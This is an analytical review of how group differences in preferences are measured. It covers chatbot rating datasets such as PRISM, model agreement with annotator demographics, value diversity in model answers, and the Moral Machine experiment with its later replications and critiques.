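On average, the regressions explained only 3% of the variation in whether a prompt belonged to a topic, but this measure is always low for rare topics, even when groups differ widely. If one group raises a topic in 4% of its prompts and an equally large group does so in 1%, group membership explains less than 1% of the variation.

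A small difference in how often two groups raise one topic can have only a small effect on a comparison between models. If the groups differ by 3 percentage points, and a model's win rate is 30 points higher on that topic than on others, the resulting gap in its win rate between the groups is only 0.9 points. Differences across several topics could add up to a larger gap, but only if most of them favoured the same model. Differences within topics could matter too. PRISM's elections topic includes questions about Donald Trump, French parties and an Australian referendum, so two groups could raise it equally often and still ask about very different things.

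Finer comparisons soon have too little data. Kirk and colleagues compared men's and women's average ratings of each model on each topic, a total of 462 comparisons. About 21,000 ratings fall within the 22 topics, or roughly 45 per comparison. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on each gender gap is about 18 points. The researchers advise caution because many of the comparisons involve few people.

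They also found 273 sets of near-identical prompts. In 84% of these sets, the participants were at least as demographically mixed as expected in a random sample of the same size. For example, 14 people asked whether God exists, and half of them were religious. People in PRISM still disagree when the prompt and answer are the same, as the widely differing ratings of the "Hello!" reply showed, so topic can't explain all the disagreement between individuals. Comparing groups within a set is still risky because participants chose their own prompts. Religious people who ask a chatbot whether God exists may differ from other religious people.

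### Different ways of using the same scale

Two groups can judge the same answers in the same way but report their judgements differently. Suppose one person rates a good answer 90 and a poor one 60, and another rates them 50 and 20. Kirk and colleagues give two possible explanations: the second person may use the slider more harshly, or the models may serve that person's community worse. Subtracting each person's average rating would correct for harshness, but it would also erase evidence of worse service. PRISM's data can't show which explanation is right. Subtracting the averages barely changed the overall ranking of models, but it could greatly change a comparison of two groups' average ratings.

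Using less of the scale can also create ties, since PRISM's rankings ignore differences of five points or less. If one group typically rates A 8 points above B, A wins, but if another group has the same opinion and moves the slider half as far, the 4-point difference counts as a tie.

In other studies, participants choose a tie directly, and groups may differ in how readily they do so. Suppose two groups both favour A by 60% to 40% when they pick a winner, but one declares ties in 10% of comparisons and the other in 30%. A then gets 54% of all votes in the first group and 42% in the second. Counting each tie as half a win shrinks this 12-point gap to 2 points, and leaving ties out removes it. The age difference in HUMAINE's tie rates would create a gap of less than 2 points in this way.

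Removing the tie button doesn't solve the problem. People with no preference must then pick an answer, as in the Moral Machine's forced choices, and groups may differ in how they pick.

### Does the question mean the same to each group?

Psychologists use the term measurement invariance for the requirement that a question work in the same way for every group. The tests for it assume that a person's answer to a question has three parts:

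answer = starting point + slope × opinion + noise

The opinion is what the researcher wants to measure, such as how violent a person thinks a post is. The slope is how much the answer changes when the opinion changes. If older people have a higher starting point on a question, they will give higher answers than younger people who hold the same opinion, so the difference between the groups' averages will be misleading.

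Nobody can observe an opinion directly, so researchers ask several questions about it and examine how the answers vary together. They then make their statistical model of the answers stricter in stages and check at each stage whether it still fits.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups |
|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which opinion |
| Weak | Also the slopes |
| Strong | Also the starting points |
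| Strict | Also the amount of noise |

Comparing the groups' average opinions requires strong invariance but not strict invariance.

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, applied these tests to judgements of hate speech. They had 170 people, mostly from Prolific, judge one hateful and one neutral social media post against statements such as "This post encourages violence". They began with 39 statements and kept 13 in the final model. They compared the 143 participants aged 18 to 33 with the other 27. Requiring the two groups to have equal slopes and equal starting points didn't make the fit significantly worse (p = 0.36 and p = 0.82), but requiring equal noise did (p = 0.00003).

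Sang and Stanton's tests show that one age group's answers were more scattered than the other's. The tests don't compare the groups' average opinions, so they don't establish the paper's conclusion that older people express different beliefs about posts that advocate violence or make groundless accusations. Only strict invariance failed, which suggests that comparing the averages would be legitimate. But with 27 older people and two posts, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in slopes or starting points.

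Most preference datasets can't support such a test because raters answered only one question about each response. HUMAINE's raters answered five per comparison, so its data might show whether, for example, trust affects older people's overall verdict as much as younger people's.

Translation can also change a question between groups. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes how professional translators put a survey's chatbot answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. The researchers left out a few prompts that made no sense in other countries, such as one about getting a good score on the SAT, an American college admissions test. But even an accurate translation can sound more formal or religious than the original. If Italians read only Italian and Brazilians only Portuguese, an analyst can't tell whether they disagree about the answer or are reacting to the translation.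 In India, half the participants read Hindi and half read English, but they chose their language, so a difference between the two halves could reflect the kind of person who prefers English. A better test would be to recruit bilingual people and assign the language at random.

### When groups judge different items

A study can also give different groups different material to judge. If one group happens to receive more of the ambiguous posts, its members will disagree with each other more and look less reliable, even if they judge each post the same way others do.

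In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such factors using 219,359 labels from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. They asked whether AI models agree more with some groups of annotators than with others. Earlier studies had given conflicting answers. One found that models agreed most with women and White people, another used the same dataset and found no such pattern for women, and a third found the closest agreement with Asian Americans.

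Alipour and colleagues had two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, label the posts using the instructions given to the human annotators. The models' labels correlated more closely with women's labels in four datasets and with men's in the fifth. In all five, they correlated less closely with Black annotators' labels than with White annotators', the only consistent difference between groups. For GPT-4o mini, the correlations were 0.42 for Black annotators and 0.67 for White annotators in one dataset, and 0.42 and 0.47 in another.

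Group size may account for part of this difference. The researchers correlated the model's labels with each group's average label for each post. In four of the datasets, White annotators made up 62% to 83% of the total and Black annotators 4% to 13%. The White average for a post would therefore tend to include more people, making it less noisy and raising its correlation with the model's labels. The difference is much smaller in a regression on individual labels, which avoids this problem. The odds that the model's label exactly matched an annotator's were 7% lower for Black annotators than for White ones. About 60% of labels matched overall, so this is a difference of less than 2 percentage points.

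The researchers then added several possible confounders to the regression:

- Difficulty: how divided the annotators were about the post.
- Sensitivity: whether the annotator rated posts as more offensive than other people who saw them did.
- Agreement: how close the annotator's label was to the average for their own gender or ethnic group.

They also included the annotator's label, since the models might be better at matching "offensive" than "not offensive". The regression's fit rose from 0.015 to 0.213 on a scale from 0 to 1.

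The researchers correctly conclude that the confounders account for more variation than demographic traits do, but this doesn't mean that the confounders explain the differences between groups. When the researchers controlled for them, the gap between Black and White annotators grew from 7% lower odds to 11%. The gap between Asian and White annotators shrank from 16% to 12%, and a small advantage for Hispanic annotators disappeared. The confounders improved the fit mostly by explaining why the models matched some labels and not others within the same group.

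It's also debatable whether sensitivity is a confounder. Suppose Black annotators rate more posts as offensive because they recognise insults that other people miss. Their higher sensitivity would then be the group difference that the researchers want to measure, and controlling for it would hide it. Difficulty is more plausibly a confounder, because a study can give harder posts to one group by accident. An analyst therefore needs some idea of what causes a factor before adjusting for it, and can't get that from the regression.

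### Answers that are too similar

A study can give every group the same prompts in the same format and still miss a real difference, because people can only choose between the answers they are shown. Suppose someone tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. One group would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and another would prefer a secular one. If all the answers are secular, the two groups may well make the same choices.

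In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, researchers, most of them at Meta, measured how often this happens. They began with the survey of 15,000 people, for which the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For 70% of the prompts, the answers differed along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The dimensions are traditional versus secular values, and concern for security (which that study calls "survival" values) versus self-expression. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose among two opposing answers, a balanced answer, and the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

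In every country, participants' scores were spread widely on both sides of the balanced position. The researchers had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used an AI judge to score the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and the range of their scores included only 41% of the human scores. When a model wrote four independent answers to a prompt, the set included, on average, a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time.

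This could make a large group difference look small. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another would choose a traditional answer if they saw one. If 15% of the sets include a traditional answer, the groups differ by only 0.15 × 60 = 9 percentage points in how often they choose one.

Part of the spread among the human participants may be noise. Each person's score on a dimension came from about seven choices, or fewer if they picked the default answer, which the main analysis excluded. Someone who chose at random among the other three answers would typically score about 0.15 or more away from the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. One could test this by checking whether people who favoured traditional answers on half of the prompts also did so on the other half. But noise is a poor explanation for the models' lean, since random choices would push scores in both directions.

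As a remedy, the paper proposes negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. The researchers did this by asking one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. With this method, 60% of sets included a traditional answer and 53% included a security-minded one. In the example above, the measured gap would rise from 9 points to 36.

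To test whether the method also helps with training, the researchers made three sets of answers to PRISM's prompts: independent answers from a single model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from a single model. An AI judge picked the answer closest to a chosen value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The same judge then compared the trained models with their untrained versions. Models trained on independent answers, even those from 21 models, won at rates close to chance, while models trained on negatively correlated answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. No people made choices in this experiment, so it shows only that models can learn such a preference from more varied answers.

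The researchers then used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied answers and a default one. They explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets analysts compare groups on the same prompts. If those ten people were evenly split between two groups, the gap between the groups on a single prompt would have a standard error of about 32 percentage points. Averaging over all 2,582 prompts would reduce it to about 0.6 points if every judgement were independent, but the true figure would be larger because the same people judged many prompts.

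The paper's most important finding about group differences comes from the survey, where values varied a lot within each country but the two dimensions didn't account for significant variation between countries. This is surprising because researchers derived these dimensions from an international survey to describe how cultures differ. The candidate answers were designed to contrast, so they can't have been too similar to reveal a difference. Perhaps national differences in values have little effect on what people want from a chatbot when they ask for travel tips. Sixty prompts can't establish this for subjects such as religion or abortion, but the result is reason to doubt large national differences in everyday use.

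Deliberately varied answers can also make differences look more important than they are. If two groups disagree only about answers that chatbots rarely give, a dataset full of such answers will show a large gap that few users would notice. Analysts need varied answers to discover what groups want, but they also need typical answers to judge how often the difference matters.

### Would people give the same answer again?

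A preference that changes from one day to the next is a poor basis for comparing groups. PRISM has little evidence on how stable people's ratings are over time. When one person rated an identical answer twice, it was nearly always because two models had given the same reply on the same screen. These repeated ratings show how precisely people use the slider, but not whether they would give the same rating a week later.

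In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested people repeatedly over two weeks. Participants from Prolific decided which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, based on details such as the years of life each would gain and how long each had waited. They judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers varied the positions of the patients and their details to make these pairs harder to recognise. They analysed responses from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

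When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, 1% or fewer of a person's answers differed from their usual choice. For the four pairs that divided participants, 10% to 14% did, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. In the second study, this means two answers from the same person to a divisive pair would differ a little under one time in five. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to a repeated pair.

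People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason for the reversals. They were also less consistent when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Many of the reversals may therefore come from people who were close to indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person can consistently think two patients have equal claims and still choose a different one each time.

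Reversals in opposite directions mostly cancel out in a large group, but they matter more in a small one. If 60 people were as inconsistent as those in the second study, the share choosing a particular patient would typically change by about 6 percentage points between two sessions, even if nobody's underlying view changed. In a group of 1,000, it would change by about 1.4 points.

Reversals also affect the average size of a gap. Suppose everyone has a firm preference but gives the opposite answer at random a fraction r of the time. The gap between two groups is then multiplied by 1 − 2r, so if r is 12%, a true gap of 30 points shrinks to about 23. If one group is less consistent than the other, reversals can also create a gap, just as careless clicking can.

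The kidney studies were small and mostly American, and they involved a much graver choice than which chatbot wrote the better email. People may be more consistent when judging chatbots, or less consistent because they care less about the choice. Boerstler and colleagues measured how consistent individuals were and didn't compare demographic groups.

### Designs that separate the causes

Giving everyone the same prompts removes confounding by topic, as long as the prompts cover a range of subjects. But people may judge a request they would never make differently from one of their own. A study can deal with this by having each participant judge some shared prompts and some of their own. Topic is the likely cause if older and younger people differ only on their own prompts, but not if they differ by about as much on both.

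Repeating some items a week or two later, with the answer options in a different order, shows how consistently people in each group answer. An analyst can then estimate how far inconsistent answers have shrunk or exaggerated the gap between groups. Repetition alone can't reveal a biased question, because people may misread it the same way each time.

Researchers can test whether groups understand a question differently by randomising its wording. Half of each group might see "Which answer is better?" and the other half "Which answer would you rather receive?" If the age gap is 12 points with one wording and 2 with the other, at least part of it depends on how people understand the question. Researchers can also randomise other features, such as whether there is a tie button or whether people rate answers on a slider or pick a winner. The kidney studies randomised the order of the patients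 and their details but not the wording, so they can't show how much the wording mattered.

But these experiments need a lot of people. With 500 younger and 500 older participants, the standard error on an age gap is about 3 points. If half of each group sees a different wording, the standard error on the change in the gap is about 6 points, and reducing it to 3 would take 4,000 participants in total.

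## Have the Moral Machine's country and group differences held up?

The Moral Machine's results came out in 2018, so other researchers have had years to check them. They are a useful test case because the experiment compared countries and some of the differences surprised the people who found them.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that opened in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it stayed on course and killed one group or swerved and killed another. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million choices.

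Each session had 13 dilemmas, one of them completely random. The other 12 came in pairs, each pair focusing on one of six attributes: species (humans or pets), number of characters, age, gender, fitness or social status. A gender dilemma, for example, might have a woman and a girl on one side and a man and a boy on the other. In every dilemma, the program also randomised three other attributes, making nine in total. These were whether sparing a group required a swerve, whether its members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether any pedestrians were crossing legally.

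The researchers measured each attribute's influence by its average marginal component effect, which for age is

effect = P(a group is spared if young) − P(a group is spared if old)

averaged over all the other attributes. The result was 0.49. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and must be about 0.745 and 0.255. In other words, players spared the younger group about three times out of four. Randomisation makes the comparison fair, because younger groups were no more likely than older ones to be crossing legally or to be in the car's path.

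The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effects of gender and fitness were smaller, and the preference for staying on course was weak, at 0.06. These sizes depend partly on the mix of dilemmas. In the supplement, Awad and colleagues estimate that giving equal weight to dilemmas with similar characters on both sides would roughly halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species. This affects comparisons between countries less, because players everywhere saw the same kinds of dilemma.

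### Differences between individuals

After a session, players could fill in a survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and 492,921 did. The researchers estimated how these six traits affected each of the nine preferences. They describe all the effects as small, and the most notable ones involved gender and religion. According to the paper, men were "0.06% less inclined to spare females", and a one-standard-deviation increase in religiosity made people 0.09% more inclined to spare humans.

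These figures are probably 6 and 9 percentage points. The regressions predicted a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a player spared the women, and on that scale a coefficient of 0.06 means 6 points. A true gap of 0.06 points would also have been too small to detect. With two gender dilemmas per person and women making up about 27% of survey takers, the standard error of the difference between men and women would be about 0.1 points.

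A 6-point difference is modest, but so is the preference for women. On the supplement's charts, the gender effect ranges from roughly 0 to 0.3 across countries, so between 50% and 65% of choices favoured women. The gap between men and women in the same country could therefore be almost half the gap between the two most extreme countries.

Awad and colleagues compared groups of players, such as men and women, the oldest and youngest quarters, and the most and least religious quarters. In every comparison, both groups leaned the same way on all nine attributes and differed only in how strongly. Each comparison used only one trait, so a combination such as older religious men could still be an exception.

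### Three clusters of countries

The researchers calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 players. They converted each effect to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies from the average across countries. A clustering program then started with every country in its own group and repeatedly combined the two groups whose merger added least to the variation within groups. Stopping at three groups gave a Western cluster (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern one (Latin America, France and some territories with French influence).

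The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were both weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. It stood out most for its strong preferences for sparing women and fit people, which Awad and colleagues call "striking peculiarities". They don't test a cause or suggest why Latin America and France should share these preferences.

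The clusters again differ mostly in the strength of their preferences. Countries' age effects run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so even the countries that favoured the young least spared them about 70% of the time. The z-scores hide this, and they also give every attribute equal weight in the clustering, although countries' effects range from about 0.3 to 0.7 for sparing humans and only from about 0 to 0.1 for staying on course. A difference of a few percentage points on an attribute that hardly anyone cares about can therefore move a country away from its neighbours.

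Chance also affects the estimates for small countries, despite the huge dataset. Countries had between 101 and 448,125 players. Players made about 17 choices on average, so a country with 101 players supplied about 270 choices in age dilemmas. The standard error on its age effect would be about 0.05, a quarter of the range between countries. Large countries don't have this problem, but the program treated all 130 countries alike.

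A clustering program will also divide any set of countries into three, even if they vary smoothly. To check whether their groups were meaningful, Awad and colleagues stopped the merging at nine groups and compared these with the nine regions of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which is based on surveys of people's values. When they paired each group with one region, 54% of the countries matched, far more than in any realistic random grouping. This is good evidence that culturally similar countries played similarly, but weaker evidence for the particular clusters, since nearly half of the countries didn't match. The group that contained Britain and the United States also contained Bangladesh, Iraq and Vietnam, while Sri Lanka and Singapore were grouped with Scandinavia.

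The Southern cluster also has some odd members. French influence could explain why one smaller group within it contains France, Algeria, Morocco and New Caledonia, but not why that group also contains Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Mongolia. The French version of the website might have affected answers, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only dilemmas for which players hadn't opened the written description. The three clusters reappeared with small changes, mostly among the countries linked to France.

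### Who played

Most players who took the survey were men, had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. The researchers acknowledge that people chose whether to play, and warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want.

"The Moral Machine Experiment" tested the effect of the demographic imbalance in its sample in one country, the United States. It divided American survey takers into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, 20 of which were empty, and reweighted the rest to match census data. Eight of the nine effects kept their direction and order. The exception was the preference for pedestrians over passengers, one of the smallest.

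This makes it less likely that the shortage of women and older people distorted the American averages. Awad and colleagues say that the adjustment assumes the players in each cell resembled the non-players, and that they would have to repeat it for the other 129 countries to draw conclusions about differences between countries. Adjusting the American data can't show whether players in Peru were less typical of their country than players in Norway were of theirs.

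The researchers also argue that the match with established cultural groupings is a sign of reliable data. The match does rule out pure noise, but the kinds of people who choose to play can also vary with a country's culture and wealth. If only well-off city-dwellers played in poorer countries, while a broader range of people played in richer ones, countries with similar economies would have similarly distorted samples and could cluster together for that reason.

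### What people choose when equality is an option

The Moral Machine had no option for treating people equally, so a player who thought a car should ignore gender still had to let either the men or the women die. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of leaving out that option.

They recruited people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, aiming to match each population on age, gender and ethnicity, and kept the 2,352 who passed their attention checks. They asked eight direct questions, such as whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. A randomly chosen half saw only those two options, while the other half could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally.

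The half of participants who had to choose whom to save gave answers that closely matched the Moral Machine's overall results, so the general pattern held up with a different sample and a simpler method. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of them saved the women. But when participants could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. German ethics guidelines for automated driving also require equal treatment. It was the most popular answer to every question where it was offered, except whether to save more people or fewer, and about 80% chose it when the question was about children and elderly people.

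The 87.7% corresponds to a gender effect of about 0.75, much larger than in the Moral Machine, where no country's effect was much above 0.3. The effect was probably larger because Bigman and Gray's participants had only gender to go on, whereas Moral Machine players could also consider who was crossing legally or whether the car would have to swerve. Both results make sense if many people use gender mainly when they have no better way to decide.

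Tie-breaking could produce a large difference between countries that agree about what cars should do. Suppose that in each of two countries, 90% of players want cars to ignore gender and 10% want them to save women. When forced to choose, the 90% in the first country pick women and men equally often, while those in the second pick women 60% of the time, perhaps out of politeness. Players spare women in 55% of choices in the first country and 64% in the second, which gives gender effects of 0.10 and 0.28. The difference of 0.18 is more than half of the range across all countries in the Moral Machine, and it comes entirely from people who would rather not use gender.

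The Moral Machine researchers replied in the same issue of *Nature* that players could ignore age or gender by deciding on some other basis, and that those effects would have vanished if millions had done so. This is a fair point about age, since an effect of 0.49 is hard to reconcile with most players trying to ignore it. The researchers also suggested that people may not have a single, settled preference for either method to measure.

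Their main objection was that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's questions mention killing and the third doesn't. The third option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less appealing.

Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, they told 843 Americans that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still preferred this for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), though 53.1% now wanted cars to favour people obeying the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only factors such as the number of people at risk over one that also considered age, gender and status.

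The new wording lowered support for equality. The manuscript of *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, reports a fall of 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. (The published version has "by 16 percentage points to 27%", which is probably an editing error.) Some of the fall may be due to a different sample, because the second study recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk instead of Prolific and had no British participants. But wording can hardly explain why over 90% of participants favoured ignoring gender.

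The reply also reported unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 dilemmas, players could set a slider for each attribute, such as one with a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. The middle position meant treating both equally, and the sliders used no loaded words. The 585,531 people who used them confirmed strong preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally. For social status they most often chose equality, although their choices in the dilemmas had favoured executives over homeless people.

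Each slider started at a position estimated from the player's earlier choices. People tend to leave sliders near where they start, so this probably made players' slider settings match their choices in the dilemmas more closely. This makes the result for status more convincing, because players had to move that slider away from their own apparent preference.

Equality was also the most common slider setting for gender and fitness, the two attributes on which the Southern cluster stood out. The reply combines players from all countries, so it doesn't show whether Southern players set these sliders differently. Anyone with data on each slider user's country could check. If Southern players also moved the gender slider towards women, the cluster's preference would be more than a tie-breaker. If they left it in the middle, a car maker would have little reason to treat the difference as something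 Southern customers want.

### Correlations between countries

Awad and colleagues compared the country differences with economic and cultural measures to look for possible explanations. The table shows the main correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two measures rank countries in the same order.

| Country measure | Moral Machine preference | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
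| Individualism | Sparing more people | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Income per person | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Rule of law | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |

Awad and colleagues suggest a reason for each difference. People in collectivist countries may respect their elders more, for example, and people in countries with weak institutions may be used to others breaking rules. The researchers say clearly that they don't try to establish the cause. In the supplement, they suggest that the inequality finding may be an artifact, because high-status people were probably overrepresented among players, especially in unequal countries, and might have been sparing people like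 themselves.

All six correlations have small p-values, but the usual calculation treats each country as a separate piece of evidence. Countries inherit languages, religions and institutions from common ancestors and copy them from neighbours. Most Latin American countries share a colonial history and have unusually high inequality. If they also tend to favour executives in such dilemmas, for whatever reason, they will produce a correlation between inequality and a preference for sparing high-status people. Twenty countries would then appear to confirm a pattern that arose only once. For the same reason, an analyst might well find a "significant" correlation between moral choices and the word order of national languages.

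A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose that countries come in families of m members, and that a and b are the shares of the variation in the two measures that lie between families. Then n related countries carry about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × a × b)

unrelated ones. For the correlation between women's health and sparing women, n is 104. With ten families of about ten countries, and 60% of the variation in both measures between families, those 104 countries are worth about 24. The p-value would rise from 0.0025 to about 0.17. The stronger correlation between individualism and sparing more people would survive the same adjustment, with a p-value of about 0.015. The families and the 60% are only illustrative, but they show that the weaker correlations in the table could easily be accidents of history.

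The Moral Machine's own data suggest that countries are not independent observations. The supplement reports that countries whose populations share more recent ancestry with the US population made choices more like those of Americans. The researchers measured ancestry using genes that don't affect behaviour, as an indicator of how long populations have been separate. The result is evidence that country differences are systematic, as the researchers say, but it also means that related countries tend to give similar answers, so the p-values in the table are too small. The paper tests whether several correlations hold after controlling for other national characteristics, but it uses ordinary regressions, which still treat the countries as independent.

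### The dispute over relational mobility

A later argument shows what can happen when analysts do allow for this. The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode with three older puzzles in which a runaway rail car is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert the car to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so they survive only because the one person's body stops the car. In Footbridge, the bystander has to push a large person off a bridge into the car's path to save the five.

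Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people. On average, 81% of people in a country accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but acceptance rates differed, especially within Asia.

To explain the levels, the researchers focused on relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Earlier experiments had found that people trust someone less who endorses sacrificing one person to save five. The researchers reasoned that a bad reputation does more harm where friends are hard to replace, so people there should be less willing to endorse the sacrifice. As they expected, relational mobility correlated with endorsement, at 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The correlations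 held up when they controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity.

The correlations between relational mobility and acceptance of sacrifice came from only 23 countries, since nobody had measured relational mobility in the rest. Most of the pattern came from the Asian countries. Among them alone, the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.95, but the published p-values imply that there were only six Asian countries. The other countries clustered together, with high mobility and high acceptance of sacrifice. A third factor that separated a few Asian countries from the rest could have produced much the same result.

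Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson then reanalysed the data with a model that allowed for relationships between countries. Relational mobility no longer predicted answers to Switch or Loop, but it predicted answers to Footbridge more strongly than before. In *Reply to Claessens et al*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that this might be right. They noted that every experiment they knew of that had found damage to a person's reputation used Footbridge or a similar dilemma. Two experiments with Switch alone had found no such damage, though both took place in North America.

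This revision is reasonable, but it shows how flexible the explanation was. The original paper had used the same research on reputation to predict an effect in all three dilemmas. If only Footbridge damages a reputation, then relational mobility can't explain why countries differ on Switch and Loop, and the researchers concede that this leaves a "mystery".

The reply also describes the two analyses as distant points in a "multiverse of possible analyses". Besides treating related countries differently, the reanalysis included countries with fewer than 200 participants, which the original had left out, and its statistical models differed in other ways. It's therefore unclear which change removed the link for Switch and Loop. Running every reasonable combination of these choices could help identify it. Three choices with two options each would give eight analyses, and a link that appeared in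 all eight would deserve more confidence than one that appeared only when countries with few participants were excluded.

Both sides used data from the same volunteers, so even the Footbridge result still needs new data. Other research gives little support to the broader idea that relational mobility shapes moral behaviour. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* reports two preregistered studies. The first found no link between relational mobility and altruism or trust until the analysis controlled for environmental harshness and how societies had traditionally obtained food. Mobility then predicted slightly more altruism but less trust. The second study found no link with cooperation, general trust or judgements of antisocial behaviour. Neither study used trolley dilemmas, so they don't settle the Footbridge question.

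### Which differences appear in new samples

The ranking of the dilemmas by how willing people are to accept the sacrifice has held up much better than the explanation for countries' levels of acceptance. For *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, a registered report, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting new data from 27,502 people in 45 countries. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, people in all 45 countries were more willing to accept the sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge.

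One hypothesis that Bago and colleagues tested was that people object to using physical force, such as pushing someone. Participants rated how acceptable a sacrifice was on a scale from 1 to 9. The study grouped countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters, the same names that the Moral Machine used. Physical force lowered the ratings in all three, by 0.85 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western.

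In one version of the dilemma, the effect of physical force was nearly twice as large in the Southern cluster as in the Western one. In another version, about people in a speedboat, the effects were 1.18, 0.72 and 0.51, and the Eastern cluster's was the largest. The planned analysis excluded participants who already knew such dilemmas. When the researchers included them, the speedboat effects were practically identical, at 0.74, 0.69 and 0.71. The effect of force is robust, but the differences between clusters depended on the story and on who was in the sample.

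Another prediction in the study was that force would matter more when the victim's death was necessary to save the others rather than a side effect. The evidence was overwhelming in the Western cluster but inconclusive in the Eastern one, where the Bayes factor was 0.6, meaning the data were slightly more probable if there was no such effect. The Eastern sample had 323 people and the Western one 2,971, so the same effect would be much harder to detect in the East, and the differing results aren't evidence of a cultural difference.

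The planned exclusions removed 80.6% of participants and affected the clusters differently. They ruled out 56% of Western participants and 43% of Eastern ones for already knowing about such dilemmas. Western participants failed one of the attention checks less often than Eastern ones (7% versus 19%). The remaining participants may therefore be more typical of their countries in some clusters than in others.

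Bago and colleagues found no strong association between individualism and people's judgements of the dilemmas, though they had expected people in collectivist countries to be less willing to sacrifice one person for several. Their result is the closest thing to an independent test of the strongest Moral Machine correlation in the table, between individualism and sparing more people, and it counts against that correlation. It is only a partial test, because pushing someone off a bridge raises objections that don't arise when a car has to hit one group or another.

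Some differences between countries have reappeared. Awad and colleagues' 42-country paper cites an earlier survey, with random samples of about 1,000 people, in which Chinese participants accepted the sacrifice less often than Americans or Russians in all three dilemmas. Awad and colleagues found the same gap between China and the United States among their volunteers, who were recruited very differently, so selection is a less likely explanation. By contrast, one small study had found that Russians accepted sacrifice less often than a group of Americans, Canadians and Britons, but the larger survey found no difference between Russians and Americans.

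Even the Chinese result is weak evidence about East and West in general. The United States is among the Western countries most willing to accept the sacrifice, and China and Japan are among the Eastern countries least willing to. Comparing the United States with either one exaggerates the typical difference between the two regions.

In the same paper, the researchers distinguished real variation from noise by plotting each country's gap between two dilemmas against its number of participants. Only chance differences shrink as samples grow. Countries with few participants varied widely in the gap between Switch and Loop, but those with many converged on about the same figure, so most of that variation was noise. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied at least as much among countries with many participants as among those with few, which suggests real differences. Plotting the gender effect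 in the car dilemmas against each country's number of players would show whether the Southern cluster's preference for women holds in its countries with the most players.

### What remains untested

The table shows how the main claims have fared in these studies.

| Claim | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People favour humans, larger groups, the young, women and so on | Bigman and Gray asked Americans and Britons about eight of the nine attributes, with two options | Held |
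| People want cars to consider gender, fitness and status | Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment | Most people chose equality |
| Switch is more acceptable than Footbridge everywhere | Bago and colleagues collected new data in 45 countries | Held |
| Individualist countries care more about saving the larger number | Bago and colleagues used different dilemmas | No strong association |
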